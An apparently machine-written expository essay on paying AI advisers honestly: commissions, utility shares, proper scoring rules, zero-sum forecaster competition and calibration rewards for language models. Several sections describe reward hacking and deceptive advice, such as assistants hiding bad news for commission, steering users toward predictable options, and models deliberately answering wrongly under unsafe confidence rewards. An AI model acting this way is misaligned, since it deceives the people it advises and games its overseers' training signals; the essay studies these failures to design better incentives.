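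A true share requires the assistant to pay when the person loses. Suppose it has no commission and receives b after a good purchase, but the law or its contract protects it from paying anything after a bad one. If a product has probability p of suiting her, selling it earns the assistant bp on average, so the assistant gains by recommending every product with p above zero.

A fixed fee can restore the incentive. If the assistant receives 2b after a good purchase, b when the person buys nothing and zero after a bad purchase, the differences between the payments are the same as under a true share. But the arrangement costs an extra b for every user, including those who never needed advice.

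The assistant may also want to withdraw if it learns bad news that will probably make its share negative. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this isn't a problem if the person can always walk away with a utility of zero. But a purchase that looked good in advance can still turn out badly, so the fee is still necessary if the assistant can't pay for losses.

### A share large enough to pay for research

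*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, proves that only shares, given or sold, work for recommendations. The proof also shows that any positive share gives an assistant that already has the information a strict incentive to recommend the best action. Even a trillionth would be enough. But if the assistant still has to find the information, its share of the benefit must cover the cost of finding it. Suppose that learning whether a product suits the buyer is worth 0.3 to her on average, and the research costs 0.1. The research is worth doing, but an assistant with a share b does it only if 0.3b is at least 0.1, so b must be at least one third.

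*How (not) to pay for advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) shows in a model that commissions from product providers can also induce a broker to learn which specialized product fits a customer, as long as the customer is wary of the broker's incentives.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's minimum-regret contracts are for a client who doesn't know what research is possible or what it costs. She must choose from a finite set of actions, and each of n experts can acquire at most one piece of information. She cannot observe their effort or verify their reports, but she understands the combined report well enough to take the action it favors. She can base payments only on the forecast for that action and on the outcome. Payments are subtracted from her utility, which is set to zero for the best action without research, and experts must accept negative payments when she loses. An expert who honestly reports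 having learned nothing must have an expected payment of at least zero. The experts know one another's options and costs.

Her *regret* is what she would get if she knew everything about the available research and could order the best of it at cost, minus what she actually gets after paying the experts.

Suppose one expert can do one piece of research, worth H to the person before costs, and gets a share b of that value. If the research costs no more than bH, the expert does it and the person keeps (1 − b)H. Her regret is then bH minus the cost, which is highest when the research is free. If the research costs slightly more than bH, the expert does nothing and her regret is almost (1 − b)H. A share of either 10 or 90 percent therefore risks a regret of up to 90 percent of H. A share of one half minimizes the worst-case regret, at H/2.

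With n experts, the best contract gives each of them 1/(n + 1) of the person's utility, and her regret is at most n/(n + 1) of the value of the best research. No other contract achieves this bound, even one that also rewards accurate forecasts. To achieve it with one expert, she can pay at most H/2 on average for research worth H if the research costs the expert nothing, but she must pay at least H/2 if it costs the expert just under H/2. Since she can't tell these cases apart, she must always pay H/2 on average, however the outcomes are distributed, and only a linear share does this. With several experts, the bound applies to the equilibrium that is best for her, because there may also be one in which nobody does any research.

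One half is a large share to pay for advice, and she can pay less if she knows that research costs little relative to its value. Extending results by Chassang and Carroll, Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that if she pays one expert a share b, she keeps at least (1 − b)(v − k/b) for any available research with value v and cost k. If the cost is at most 1 percent of the value, a share of 10 percent guarantees her at least 81 percent of the value. An AI shopping assistant is probably closer to this case, since it can compare a few hundred products at little cost.

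Linear contracts are also optimal in the worst case in some related problems. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) cites Carroll's result that they are when a principal knows only some of the actions open to an agent. But *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (2024) finds that they do not minimize worst-case regret in a different agency setting, so the case for a share of exactly one half depends on what the client is assumed to know.

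A large share also doesn't help if nobody can observe the outcome. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) finds that, roughly, a principal can induce an expert to acquire a given piece of information only if the principal can observe enough to reward the expert correctly for learning slightly more. If a patient's records show whether she survived but not how she felt, a payment based on those records gives her doctor no reason to find out which treatment would leave her in less pain.

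## Scoring the assistant's forecasts

Sometimes nobody can measure how well a decision turned out for the person, but the facts behind it later become known. A clinic may not know how much a patient suffered, but a biopsy shows whether her tumour was malignant. In such cases, the designer can ask the assistant beforehand for the probabilities of those facts and reward it according to how well its answers fit what is found.

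A *scoring rule* S(q, x) sets in advance the payment for reporting probability q for an event, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An assistant that believes the probability is p expects to earn pS(q, 1) + (1 − p)S(q, 0). The rule is *proper* if, for every p, reporting p maximizes this expected payment, and *strictly proper* if p is always the only report that does.

Some natural payments fail this test. Suppose the assistant earns q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. At p = 0.7 it expects 0.3 + 0.4q, so its best report is 1. Other payments are proper but too weak to be useful. Border points out in his lecture notes, *Convexity and incentive design*, that even a constant payment is proper. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010), in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*, list a rule that pays only if the outcome is the one the expert rated most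 likely. An assistant paid this way for a diagnosis has no reason to mention that a second disease is almost as likely as the first.

### The quadratic score

The best-known strictly proper rule dates from 1950, when Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasters. The assistant pays a penalty of (x − q)², so its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even with an honest report. The second is the extra penalty for reporting q instead of p. If the assistant believes the probability is 0.3, its average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.3, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 0.6. Small exaggerations add very little to the penalty, since reporting 0.31 adds only 0.0001. That is harmless if the assistant has nothing else to gain, but a commission could outweigh such a small penalty and distort the report.

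### Why convex curves give proper scores

Let V(p) be what the assistant expects to earn by honestly reporting p. If the person adopts the reported probability as her own, this is the same V as in the test for disclosure. McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971) characterised all proper rules in terms of V. A rule is proper exactly when V is convex and the payments are

S(q, 1) = V(q) + (1 − q)V′(q) and S(q, 0) = V(q) − qV′(q).

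The scoring rule is strictly proper when V is strictly convex, meaning that its curve has no straight stretches. According to Border, McCarthy stated this result without proof, and Hendrickson and Buehler gave a full proof in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971).

The formulas can be pictured using any curve that bends upwards over the interval from 0 to 1. When the assistant reports q, it picks the straight line that touches the curve at q. The line's height at 1 is the assistant's payment if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the payment if it doesn't. If the assistant believes the probability is p, its expected payment is the line's height at p. None of these lines rises above the curve, so the assistant expects to earn the most by reporting p, which picks the line that touches the curve there. For Brier's rule, the curve is V(p) = −p(1 − p), and the line for q is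 (q − p)² below it at p.

Scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize errors. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gave to what happened. If an event happens after the assistant gave it a probability of 1 percent, the penalty is 4.6 under the logarithmic score and 0.98 under the Brier score. At 0.1 percent, the penalties are 6.9 and 0.998. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

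These results assume that the assistant cares only about its average payment. For a risk-averse adviser, Fang and colleagues set the payment by applying the inverse of the adviser's utility function to the score. For example, if an adviser values money by its square root and scores are never negative, the payment is the square of the score.

Because V is strictly convex under a strictly proper rule, the assistant gets a lower expected score if it merges cases to which it gives different probabilities. *Calibration*, a common measure of forecast quality, doesn't penalize such merging. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 30 percent happen 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In the commission example, where the product suits 30 percent of buyers, all four policies in the table are calibrated if the assistant reports the probability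 that each message justifies.

| What the assistant tells her | Probabilities reported | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Everything | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| "Buy" in every good case and 1/7 of bad ones | 0 or 0.75 | 0.075 |
| "Buy" in every good case and 3/7 of bad ones | 0 or 0.5 | 0.15 |

A calibration check would therefore pass even the garbling that maximizes the commission.

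### A score made from the person's own decision

Proper scores are closely related to shares of utility. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that virtually any decision problem yields a proper score. The designer takes the assistant's report q, works out the action a(q) that would be best for the person if q were right, and pays the assistant what that action would have been worth to her given the facts that came to light:

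S(q, ω) = u(a(q), ω).

A false report cannot raise the assistant's expected reward, because it can only replace the action that is best under the assistant's true belief with one that is no better. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) states that a score is proper if and only if some utility function generates it in this way. Every proper score therefore gives the assistant a share of the utility that some decision maker, real or hypothetical, would get from acting on the report.

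To use such a score, the designer has to know in advance what each outcome would be worth to her, but nobody has to measure her utility afterwards. The payment doesn't depend on what she does, so the assistant earns as much when she misreads a good forecast as when she understands it. This protects the assistant from her mistakes, but also removes its incentive to make the forecast clear.

In the commission example, the assistant reports the probability that the product suits the buyer. If it reports less than 0.5, it earns nothing, because the buyer's best action is then not to buy. If it reports 0.5 or more, it earns 1 if the product suits her and loses 1 if not. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) notes that any two-way decision produces a threshold rule of this kind. The rule is proper but not strictly proper.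 For example, an assistant that believes the probability is 0.9 expects to earn 0.8 whether it reports 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

### When the slack matters

This slack doesn't harm the first buyer, because she buys after any report from 0.5 to 1. It can harm a second buyer who reads the same forecast and would lose 4 instead of 1 on an unsuitable product. She should buy only if the probability is at least 0.8. If the assistant believes 0.6 and its pay depends on the first buyer's decision, it can report 0.9 without losing pay. The second buyer then buys and loses 1 on average.

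The designer can remove the slack by adding up the scores of many users, since a sum of proper scores is also proper. Suppose users' thresholds t are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a user with threshold t gains 1 − t from a suitable product and loses t from an unsuitable one. If the assistant believes 0.6 and reports 0.9, the 30 percent of users with thresholds between those figures buy when they shouldn't. They lose 0.15 on average, or 0.045 when averaged over all users. In general the loss is (q − p)²/2, half the extra Brier penalty. Brier's score is therefore equivalent to an equal share in users' decisions at every possible threshold, while other proper scores give some thresholds more weight than others.

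The same calculation applies to a single user if the assistant doesn't know her threshold. If the designer knows it and uses it to compute the payment, an assistant that thinks any threshold is possible does best by reporting exactly what it believes, because any exaggeration might push her over her threshold. If the designer doesn't know her threshold either, a strictly proper score is the natural choice, since an honest probability is useful to every user.

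A good average score still doesn't protect every user. If the assistant reports 0.55 when the probability is 0.45, the extra Brier penalty is only 0.01, but our first buyer makes a purchase that loses her 0.10 on average. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster that makes a long series of predictions for users whose utilities it doesn't know. The paper proves that optimizing a single score such as Brier's cannot guarantee that every user does about as well as she would by relying on the event's overall frequency. Calibrated forecasts do guarantee this, but so would always reporting the overall frequency. The paper proposes checking forecasts against all bounded proper scores at once. For yes-or-no events, checking only the threshold rules gives the right answer to within a factor of two.

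The choice among strictly proper scores also affects what a language model learns. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B five times on 7,076 questions about news events, using a different strictly proper score each time, and tested each version on 965 more. Some of the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the questions.

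Reporting the average frequency for every test question would have given a Brier penalty of 0.204. The untrained model's penalty was 0.186, and training on Brier's score lowered it to 0.165. Training on four of the five scores cut the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 11 percentage points to between 4 and 6. Training on the fifth, which puts most of its weight on thresholds near 0.5, cut it only to 9.5. The fifth score is strictly proper, but less than 1 percent of its weight lies above 0.8, so reports of 0.8 and 1 are scored almost the same. That may explain the poor result, although Turtel and colleagues made only one training run per score in the main comparison.

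### Scoring text by what readers conclude from it

Most advice is prose, with no single probability to score. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead scored the forecasts that readers make from the text. They call a model *linguistically calibrated* if its text leads readers to make calibrated forecasts.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merged them into one that stated each claim with confidence matching how often it appeared. If nine paragraphs in ten named the same band, the merged version gave that answer about 90 percent confidence. Llama then learned to write such paragraphs directly.

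The second stage used the logarithmic score. The researchers turned a trivia question into a request for a paragraph on its subject. A simulated reader, itself a trained model, used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer, with a correction to keep the probabilities summing to 1 and a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model.

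Band and colleagues then tested the paragraphs on human readers and told them to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. For comparison, they trained another version of Llama only to give correct answers.

| Training | Readers' answers correct | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| For correct answers only | 59.6% | 40 points |
| First stage | 57.4% | 16 points |
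| Both stages | 60.1% | 12 points |

The 40-point gap is what one would expect if readers of the comparison model's text were always certain and right 60 percent of the time. Most of the improvement came from teaching the model to express doubt, before readers' forecasts were scored. Scoring them reduced the gap by another 4 or 5 points and made up for a small loss of accuracy. With simulated readers, it also reduced the gap on science exam questions from 31 points to 21. On biomedical questions, the gap was still 34 points after both stages.

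These figures measure calibration, which a model could achieve by expressing the same middling confidence every time. Band and colleagues checked for this and found that the model's stated confidence varied widely and generally matched its accuracy. But vagueness seems to explain part of the improvement in accuracy in a separate test on biographies, where they attribute the first-stage model's advantage over the comparison model to a larger share of claims that were less precise but still correct. "He worked in motor racing" is more likely to be correct than "he was chief designer at Ferrari", but if true, each would count as one correct claim.

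Later work has tried other ways to convey confidence in text. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence of a long answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead rewrites answers with hedges that match a calibrated confidence. The paper uses three language models in place of human readers, after checking the models' judgements against human ratings. Scoring a model's confidence in its own answers raises another difficulty, because the model also chooses the answer whose correctness determines its score.

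### Questions that go unscored

A designer can score only forecasts that someone can later check. Turtel and colleagues excluded questions without a clear answer, and Band and colleagues removed subjective claims from the biographies before scoring them. Much of what people want advice about is subjective or has no clear answer, such as whether a job would be fulfilling. A designer could ask the assistant to forecast how satisfied the person will later be, but the advice may affect that too.

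Even among questions with clear answers, an accuracy score gives the assistant no reason to raise the ones that matter. Suppose a buyer asks whether a laptop will arrive by Friday. The assistant can earn a perfect score with a perfect forecast, without mentioning that the manufacturer has recalled the battery. If the assistant can choose which questions to answer, Brier's penalty also discourages it from raising difficult ones. The average penalty is 0.25 for an honest forecast of 0.5 and about 0.01 for one of 0.99.

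Meteorologists use "skill scores" to separate a forecaster's skill from the difficulty of the problem. Similarly, a designer could reward the assistant according to how much its forecast improves on what the person would otherwise have believed. The assistant would then gain by raising any question on which it knows more than she does. But it could be rewarded as much for news about the colour of the laptop's box as for news about the battery. To reward news about the battery more, the designer has to know how much each fact matters to the person's decision, which again requires knowing her utility.

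Scoring questions separately can also miss how the answers are connected. Dawid and Musio show that a sum of strictly proper scores is strictly proper only if the separate forecasts together determine the joint probabilities. Suppose a hospital's main generator and its backup each have a 5 percent chance of failing in a storm. An assistant that reports 5 percent for each gets the best possible expected score on both questions, even if it knows that a single flood would stop both generators and doesn't say so.

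## Scoring advice when the assistant's choice decides what is scored

A biopsy shows the same result whatever anyone predicted. But people often want to know what would happen under each of several options, and they can choose only one. If a patient has an operation, nobody learns how she would have done without it. A designer can therefore score only the forecast for the chosen option, and the assistant's advice affects which option that is.

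An honest forecaster under Brier's rule still receives an average penalty of p(1 − p) for the remaining uncertainty. The assistant can't reduce that uncertainty in the biopsy case, but it can in the operation case, by steering the patient towards whatever is easiest to predict.

Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with a version of Brier's score for several outcomes. The assistant's score is twice the probability it gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. Suppose an operation has four equally likely results, and without it the patient is certain to get the worst of the four. An honest forecast scores 1/4 on average if she has the operation and 1 if she doesn't. An assistant rewarded for accuracy therefore advises against the operation, although she can only gain from it.

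### Choosing the option with the best forecast

If the person instead asks for a forecast for every option and chooses the one that looks best, the assistant can gain by lying, as Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) restates their example, in which one option succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.25. If the assistant forecasts both honestly, she picks the first option, and its expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it claims that the first option has only a 0.2 chance but forecasts the second honestly, she picks the second, and its expected score rises to −0.56. Nobody finds out about the lie, because she never tries the first option.

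Othman and Sandholm proved that if the user always takes the option that looks best, no score gives the assistant a strict incentive to be honest about every option. A score that treats success and failure differently can still ensure that the user gets the best option and an honest forecast for it, but a score that treats all outcomes alike can't. In one such score, the assistant gets 2q − q² after a success and −q² after a failure, where q is the probability of success it reported for the chosen option. If the true probability is p, an honest assistant expects a score of p², which is 0.25 for the better option (p = 0.5) and 0.0625 for the worse one (p = 0.25).

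### Choosing at random

To get honest forecasts for every option, the person has to be willing to try them all. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash (2011) worked out which scores are proper when she chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the forecasts. The simplest method is to divide the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If she picks an option 1 percent of the time, the score for its forecast is multiplied by 100 when she does. On average, the assistant earns what it would earn if she could test every option.

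*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) applies this to a market in which each forecaster earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. The last forecaster agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the company picks wind, and the forecaster earns nothing because it left the wind forecast unchanged. If it also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and the forecaster expects to earn 2/9.

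When the choice is random and the scores are rescaled, the honest report scores 2/9 on average, whichever option the company favours. The false claim about wind now lowers the average score by 0.32, to about −0.10.

The drawback is that the company must sometimes pick an option it knows to be worse. Chen and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in a market and almost always so with a single forecaster. It may be tolerable for a choice between two similar laptops, but few patients would accept a small chance of an operation they don't need. Chen and colleagues also concede that the company's threat to choose badly may not be credible. Making bad choices rarer makes the payments more erratic, since a penalty of up to 1 becomes one of up to 1,000 for an option with a 0.1 percent chance of being picked. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang,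 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes the market creator's risk to a third party, but insurance doesn't help the person who got the worse option.

### Selling shares to the assistant

A person who wants to follow the recommendation every time has to accept a less complete forecast. Suppose one option gives her 50 units of utility for certain and another gives her 100 or nothing with equal probability. Both average 50, so she is indifferent. If the assistant earned more for an honest forecast of the certain 50 than for an honest forecast of the gamble, it would generally also earn more by recommending a certain outcome slightly below 50 over the gamble, and she would end up with the worse option.

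Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the only things the payment can therefore give the assistant a strict reason to reveal are which of her options is best and that option's expected utility. It can't do the same for the variance or the chance of a particular outcome. For example, the assistant expects the same payment whether it mentions or hides a 50 percent chance that she will get nothing.

Chen and colleagues find an exception for a person who prefers either of two equally good gambles to a coin toss between them. A score can then reward a full forecast, because she also values predictability.

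If a person cares only about expected utility, the assistant's payment must be a nonnegative share of her realized utility. The designer can sell shares to the assistant instead of giving them away, and the number it buys then reveals how much it expects her to gain. Suppose each share pays 1 percent of her gain in dollars, and the price of the next share starts at zero and rises smoothly by $1 for each share the assistant buys. If the assistant expects her to gain $600, a share is worth $6 to it, so it buys until the price reaches $6 and gets six shares for a total of $18.

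| What the assistant recommends and reports | Shares | Cost | Expected payout | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option, honest report of $600 | 6 | $18 | $36 | $18 |
| Best option, report of $400 | 4 | $8 | $24 | $16 |
| Best option, report of $800 | 8 | $32 | $48 | $16 |
| Worse option, honest report of $500 | 5 | $12.50 | $25 | $12.50 |

The assistant does best by recommending the best option and reporting its value honestly. It still bears a risk, because if the $600 is the average of a $1,400 gain and a $200 loss, the assistant loses $30 in the bad case. Chen and Kash had already given this price schedule, at twice the scale, as an example of a proper score. The payments of 2q − q² and −q² are the same schedule when the person gets 1 from a success and 0 from a failure.

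Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the result to several experts who might each hold any information. No expert may sell shares short, since it would then profit from the person's failure. The person also cannot pay experts according to how much they change her mind, as prediction markets do, because she must pay the same for any two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected utility, even if one overturns her decision and the other leaves it unchanged. They suggest paying each expert according to how much its information was worth to her in advance.

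The restriction to shares doesn't apply to an expert who can't affect the choice. In one example, the first expert knows the best option half the time. When it does, the person follows its recommendation whatever the second expert says, so she can safely pay the second expert for an accurate forecast.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson lets every forecaster influence the choice but removes the reward for steering it. Two or more forecasters predict the outcome of each option. Each forecaster's reward is its own score for the chosen option minus the average score of the others. Steering the person towards a predictable option raises everyone's score equally, so it doesn't increase anyone's reward.

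In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose one forecaster again says 0.2 for the first option, which has an even chance, and the other honestly says 0.5. The person believes the more favourable forecast for each option, so she still picks the first. The liar's expected score on that option is −0.92 and its rival's is −0.69, so the liar expects to lose about 0.22. If both said 0.2, she would pick the second option and both would earn zero. Either could then gain about 0.22 by telling the truth about the first option.

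Hudson proves that with zero-sum scoring, the person gets her best option and an honest forecast for it in every equilibrium, and that no other scoring achieves this. The designer doesn't need to know her utility, which Hudson counts as an advantage over shares. The forecasters have no strict reason to be honest about the options she doesn't take. With exactly two forecasters, she can average their forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one. With more than two, averaging works only if the forecasters can coordinate to correct a shared error.

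The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, it can again do better by steering the company's choice. Suppose two forecasters both know that solar has a 0.5 chance of making a profit. The first also knows that wind's chance is 0.2, but the second believes it is 0.4. The company averages their forecasts. If both are honest, it picks solar and neither forecaster earns anything. If the first claims that solar has no chance, solar's average falls to 0.25, below wind's 0.3. The company then picks wind, the first forecaster expects to beat its rival by 0.04 on Brier's score, and the chance of a profit falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

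Competition also fails if the forecasters care about their combined score, which is zero whatever they report. Two copies of one AI model might do so, and they would probably also make the same mistakes. In Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, models trained on the zero-sum objective didn't learn to steer the choice, and the same training largely removed steering that models had learned earlier. These experiments don't settle how much these problems matter.

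### Language models that answer wrongly on purpose

A language model that gives an answer and its confidence in that answer also chooses what the designer will score. If its reward is based only on the Brier score of its confidence, it can avoid any penalty by answering "unknown" to everything and reporting a confidence of zero.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines the Brier score with a reward for being right. The model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence c. A correct answer is therefore worth 1 − (1 − c)² = 2c − c² and a wrong one −c². These are the same rewards that made the assistant recommend the better of two options. If an answer has probability p of being right, an honest report of c = p earns p² on average, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

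They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both paragraphs. When trained on correctness alone, the model answered 63.0 percent of questions correctly, with an average gap of 37 points between confidence and accuracy. With the Brier penalty, it answered 62.1 percent correctly and the gap was 3 points. On mathematics, the gap fell from 26 points to 10 with almost no change in accuracy.

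Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the model trained on correctness to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap on HotpotQA from 37 points to only 34, while the model trained with the penalty had a gap of 9 points without such reasoning. But calibration carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points for the model trained with the penalty, 46 for the model trained on correctness, and 40 for the untrained model. The model trained with the penalty also still sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

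### When a wrong answer pays

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, ask which rewards of this kind are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They call a scheme *non-hackable* if greater confidence raises f and lowers g, honest confidence earns the most, and the expected reward for honesty rises with the probability of being right. A weaker version allows ties. For smooth rewards, the weaker version holds exactly when

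f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c, and f(0) ≥ g(0),

where f(0) and g(0) are the values as confidence approaches zero. If the two ratios are always strictly negative, the stronger version holds too.

The equality makes honest confidence optimal, and the condition at zero gives the model an incentive to be right. For an honest model, a small increase in the probability of being right is worth f(c) − g(c) per unit of probability. Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, this difference is smallest at zero confidence, so the designer only needs to check it there. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's terms, f(c) − g(c) is the number of shares the model holds in its own success, and the condition rules out short-selling.

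In Damani and colleagues' scheme, f′(c) = 2(1 − c) and g′(c) = −2c, so both ratios are −2. The model holds 2c shares, which is never negative, and the scheme is safe.

Doubling the Brier penalty makes the scoring rule unsafe. Both ratios become −4, so honest confidence is still optimal. But f(0) is now −1 and g(0) is 0, and the number of shares is 4c − 1, which is negative when confidence is below 1/4. An honest model's expected score is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 1/2. On any question it would probably get wrong, the model therefore does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. Replacing Brier's penalty with the logarithmic one raises this cutoff from 1/2 to about 0.65.

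| Chance that the best answer is right | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness plus log score | Deliberately wrong, zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues trained an even smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with each of these rewards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a version of HotpotQA with missing sources and on two sets of mathematics problems.

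| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

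With the doubled penalty, the model's correct answers fell by about a sixth on easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on hard ones. This is what one would expect if it gave up on the questions it was least likely to get right. On DeepMath it gave up entirely. On hard BigMath problems it kept trying, even though it solved fewer than a third of them and would generally have earned a higher reward by giving up. An unsafe reward therefore doesn't always produce the bad behaviour, and Tan and colleagues leave open when it does.

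A safe reward doesn't guarantee good results. A model trained with one scheme that met all the conditions, a mixture of the Brier and logarithmic scores, scored only 33.1 percent on easy DeepMath problems. The conditions describe the best policy under a reward, and training may not reach that policy.

Giving the logarithmic score less weight can make it safe. At a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, the condition f(c) ≥ g(c) holds for every confidence above 1/203, and a designer can stop the model from reporting anything lower. Tan and colleagues found no sign of deliberate wrong answers at this weight, even without such a limit.

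They also connect safe rewards to a quiz proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues, in which a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) and no answer scores 0. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. Apart from fixed amounts that favour correct answers, every scheme that meets the weaker conditions is a weighted sum of such quizzes with different values of t. Like Brier's score, these rewards are therefore equivalent to shares in the decisions of users with different thresholds for acting.

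### Who decides whether the advice was right

These rewards give every correct answer the same value. If a checker accepts vague answers, the model can raise its chance of being right by saying less. Damani and colleagues avoided this on HotpotQA by requiring an exact match with the reference answer, but open-ended advice has no reference answer. Somebody has to judge it, and the judge may be another language model that the advice can influence.

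*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes letting advice influence the decision but keeping each adviser's report away from the process that produces the verdict on it, for example by using hidden tests or later audits. Suppose honest advice earns an adviser at least γ more than any dishonest alternative when its report can't affect the verdict. If the report can shift the probability of any verdict by at most ε, and the payment varies by at most L between verdicts, honest advice still earns the most when γ is greater than 2Lε. With γ = 0.1 and L = 1, the report may shift the verdict's probability by less than 5 percentage points. If the adviser has its own interest in the decision, γ must be larger, which higher pay can achieve. But higher pay can't make up for the report's influence on the verdict, because it raises γ and L in the same proportion.

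## Dealing with a stake the adviser keeps

Paying the assistant a share of the person's utility or rewarding it for accuracy reduces the range of doubtful products it gains by recommending, but a commission can still distort its advice. If the commission cannot be removed, a designer can make the assistant's income the same for every choice, deduct the commission from its other pay, or add an adviser with the opposite stake. The designer can also require evidence or tell the person about the commission.

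### Equal margins

A *credence good* is one whose buyer can't tell, even afterwards, whether she needed what she got. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, model a customer whose problem is either minor or major. The seller diagnoses it and carries out either a cheap repair, which fixes only minor problems, or an expensive one, which fixes both. A customer whose car runs again after the expensive repair doesn't know whether the cheap one would have been enough.

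The seller's choice depends on its margin on each repair, which is the price minus the cost. Suppose the cheap repair costs the seller $100 and the expensive one $500, a working car is worth $1,000 to the customer, and 30 percent of customers have the major problem. The table's last column gives the repair's average value to the customer minus its cost to the seller.

| Repair with the higher margin | What the seller supplies | Value created per customer |
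|---|---|---|
| Expensive | The expensive repair for everyone | $500 |
| Cheap | The cheap repair for everyone | $600 |
| Neither | The repair each customer needs | $780 |

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that sellers choose equal margins on their own if customers know the costs and see the prices in advance. Customers work out from the margins which repair they would get, and pay less if it would often be the wrong one. A monopolist can capture all the value it creates, so it earns the most with equal margins, here $780 on each repair. Competing sellers also post equal margins, but competition drives those margins to zero.

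The equal-margins version of the result requires customers to be alike, be able to verify which repair they received, and stay with the seller after the diagnosis. The last condition is demanding. In the example, the monopolist charges $880 for the cheap repair and $1,280 for the expensive one. The customer accepts these prices beforehand because she expects to pay $1,000 on average, but she would rather leave once she hears that she needs the expensive repair. If she can't verify the repair, the seller can carry out the cheap one and bill her for the expensive one, which is why people advise car owners to ask the mechanic for the replaced part.

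With equal margins, the seller also loses nothing by choosing the wrong repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent seller does the right thing, and they note that a little guilt about mistreating customers would have the same effect. But a little inconvenience could have the opposite effect. If the expensive repair earns the same margin but occupies the workshop for a whole day, a busy garage will prefer the cheap one. A uniform hourly rate avoids this, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that the hourly rates common in car repair are a sign of equal margins.

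Equal margins on all products help an adviser choose between them, but not decide whether the person should buy anything. That question doesn't arise in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, because every customer gains from some repair. It is the only question in the commission example, where equal margins would require somebody to pay the assistant c whether or not the person buys. A flat fee with no commission has the same effect.

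### Subtracting the stake

Leaving the commission alone and adding a large enough reward for accuracy may seem simpler. Suppose the assistant earns c on a sale and pays a Brier penalty of k(x − q)², where q is its reported probability that the product suits the buyer, and x is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The buyer purchases the product if q is at least 0.5. If the assistant knows that the product doesn't suit her, reporting 0.5 instead of 0 earns it c and costs it k × 0.5², or k/4. The penalty stops this lie if k is at least 4c.

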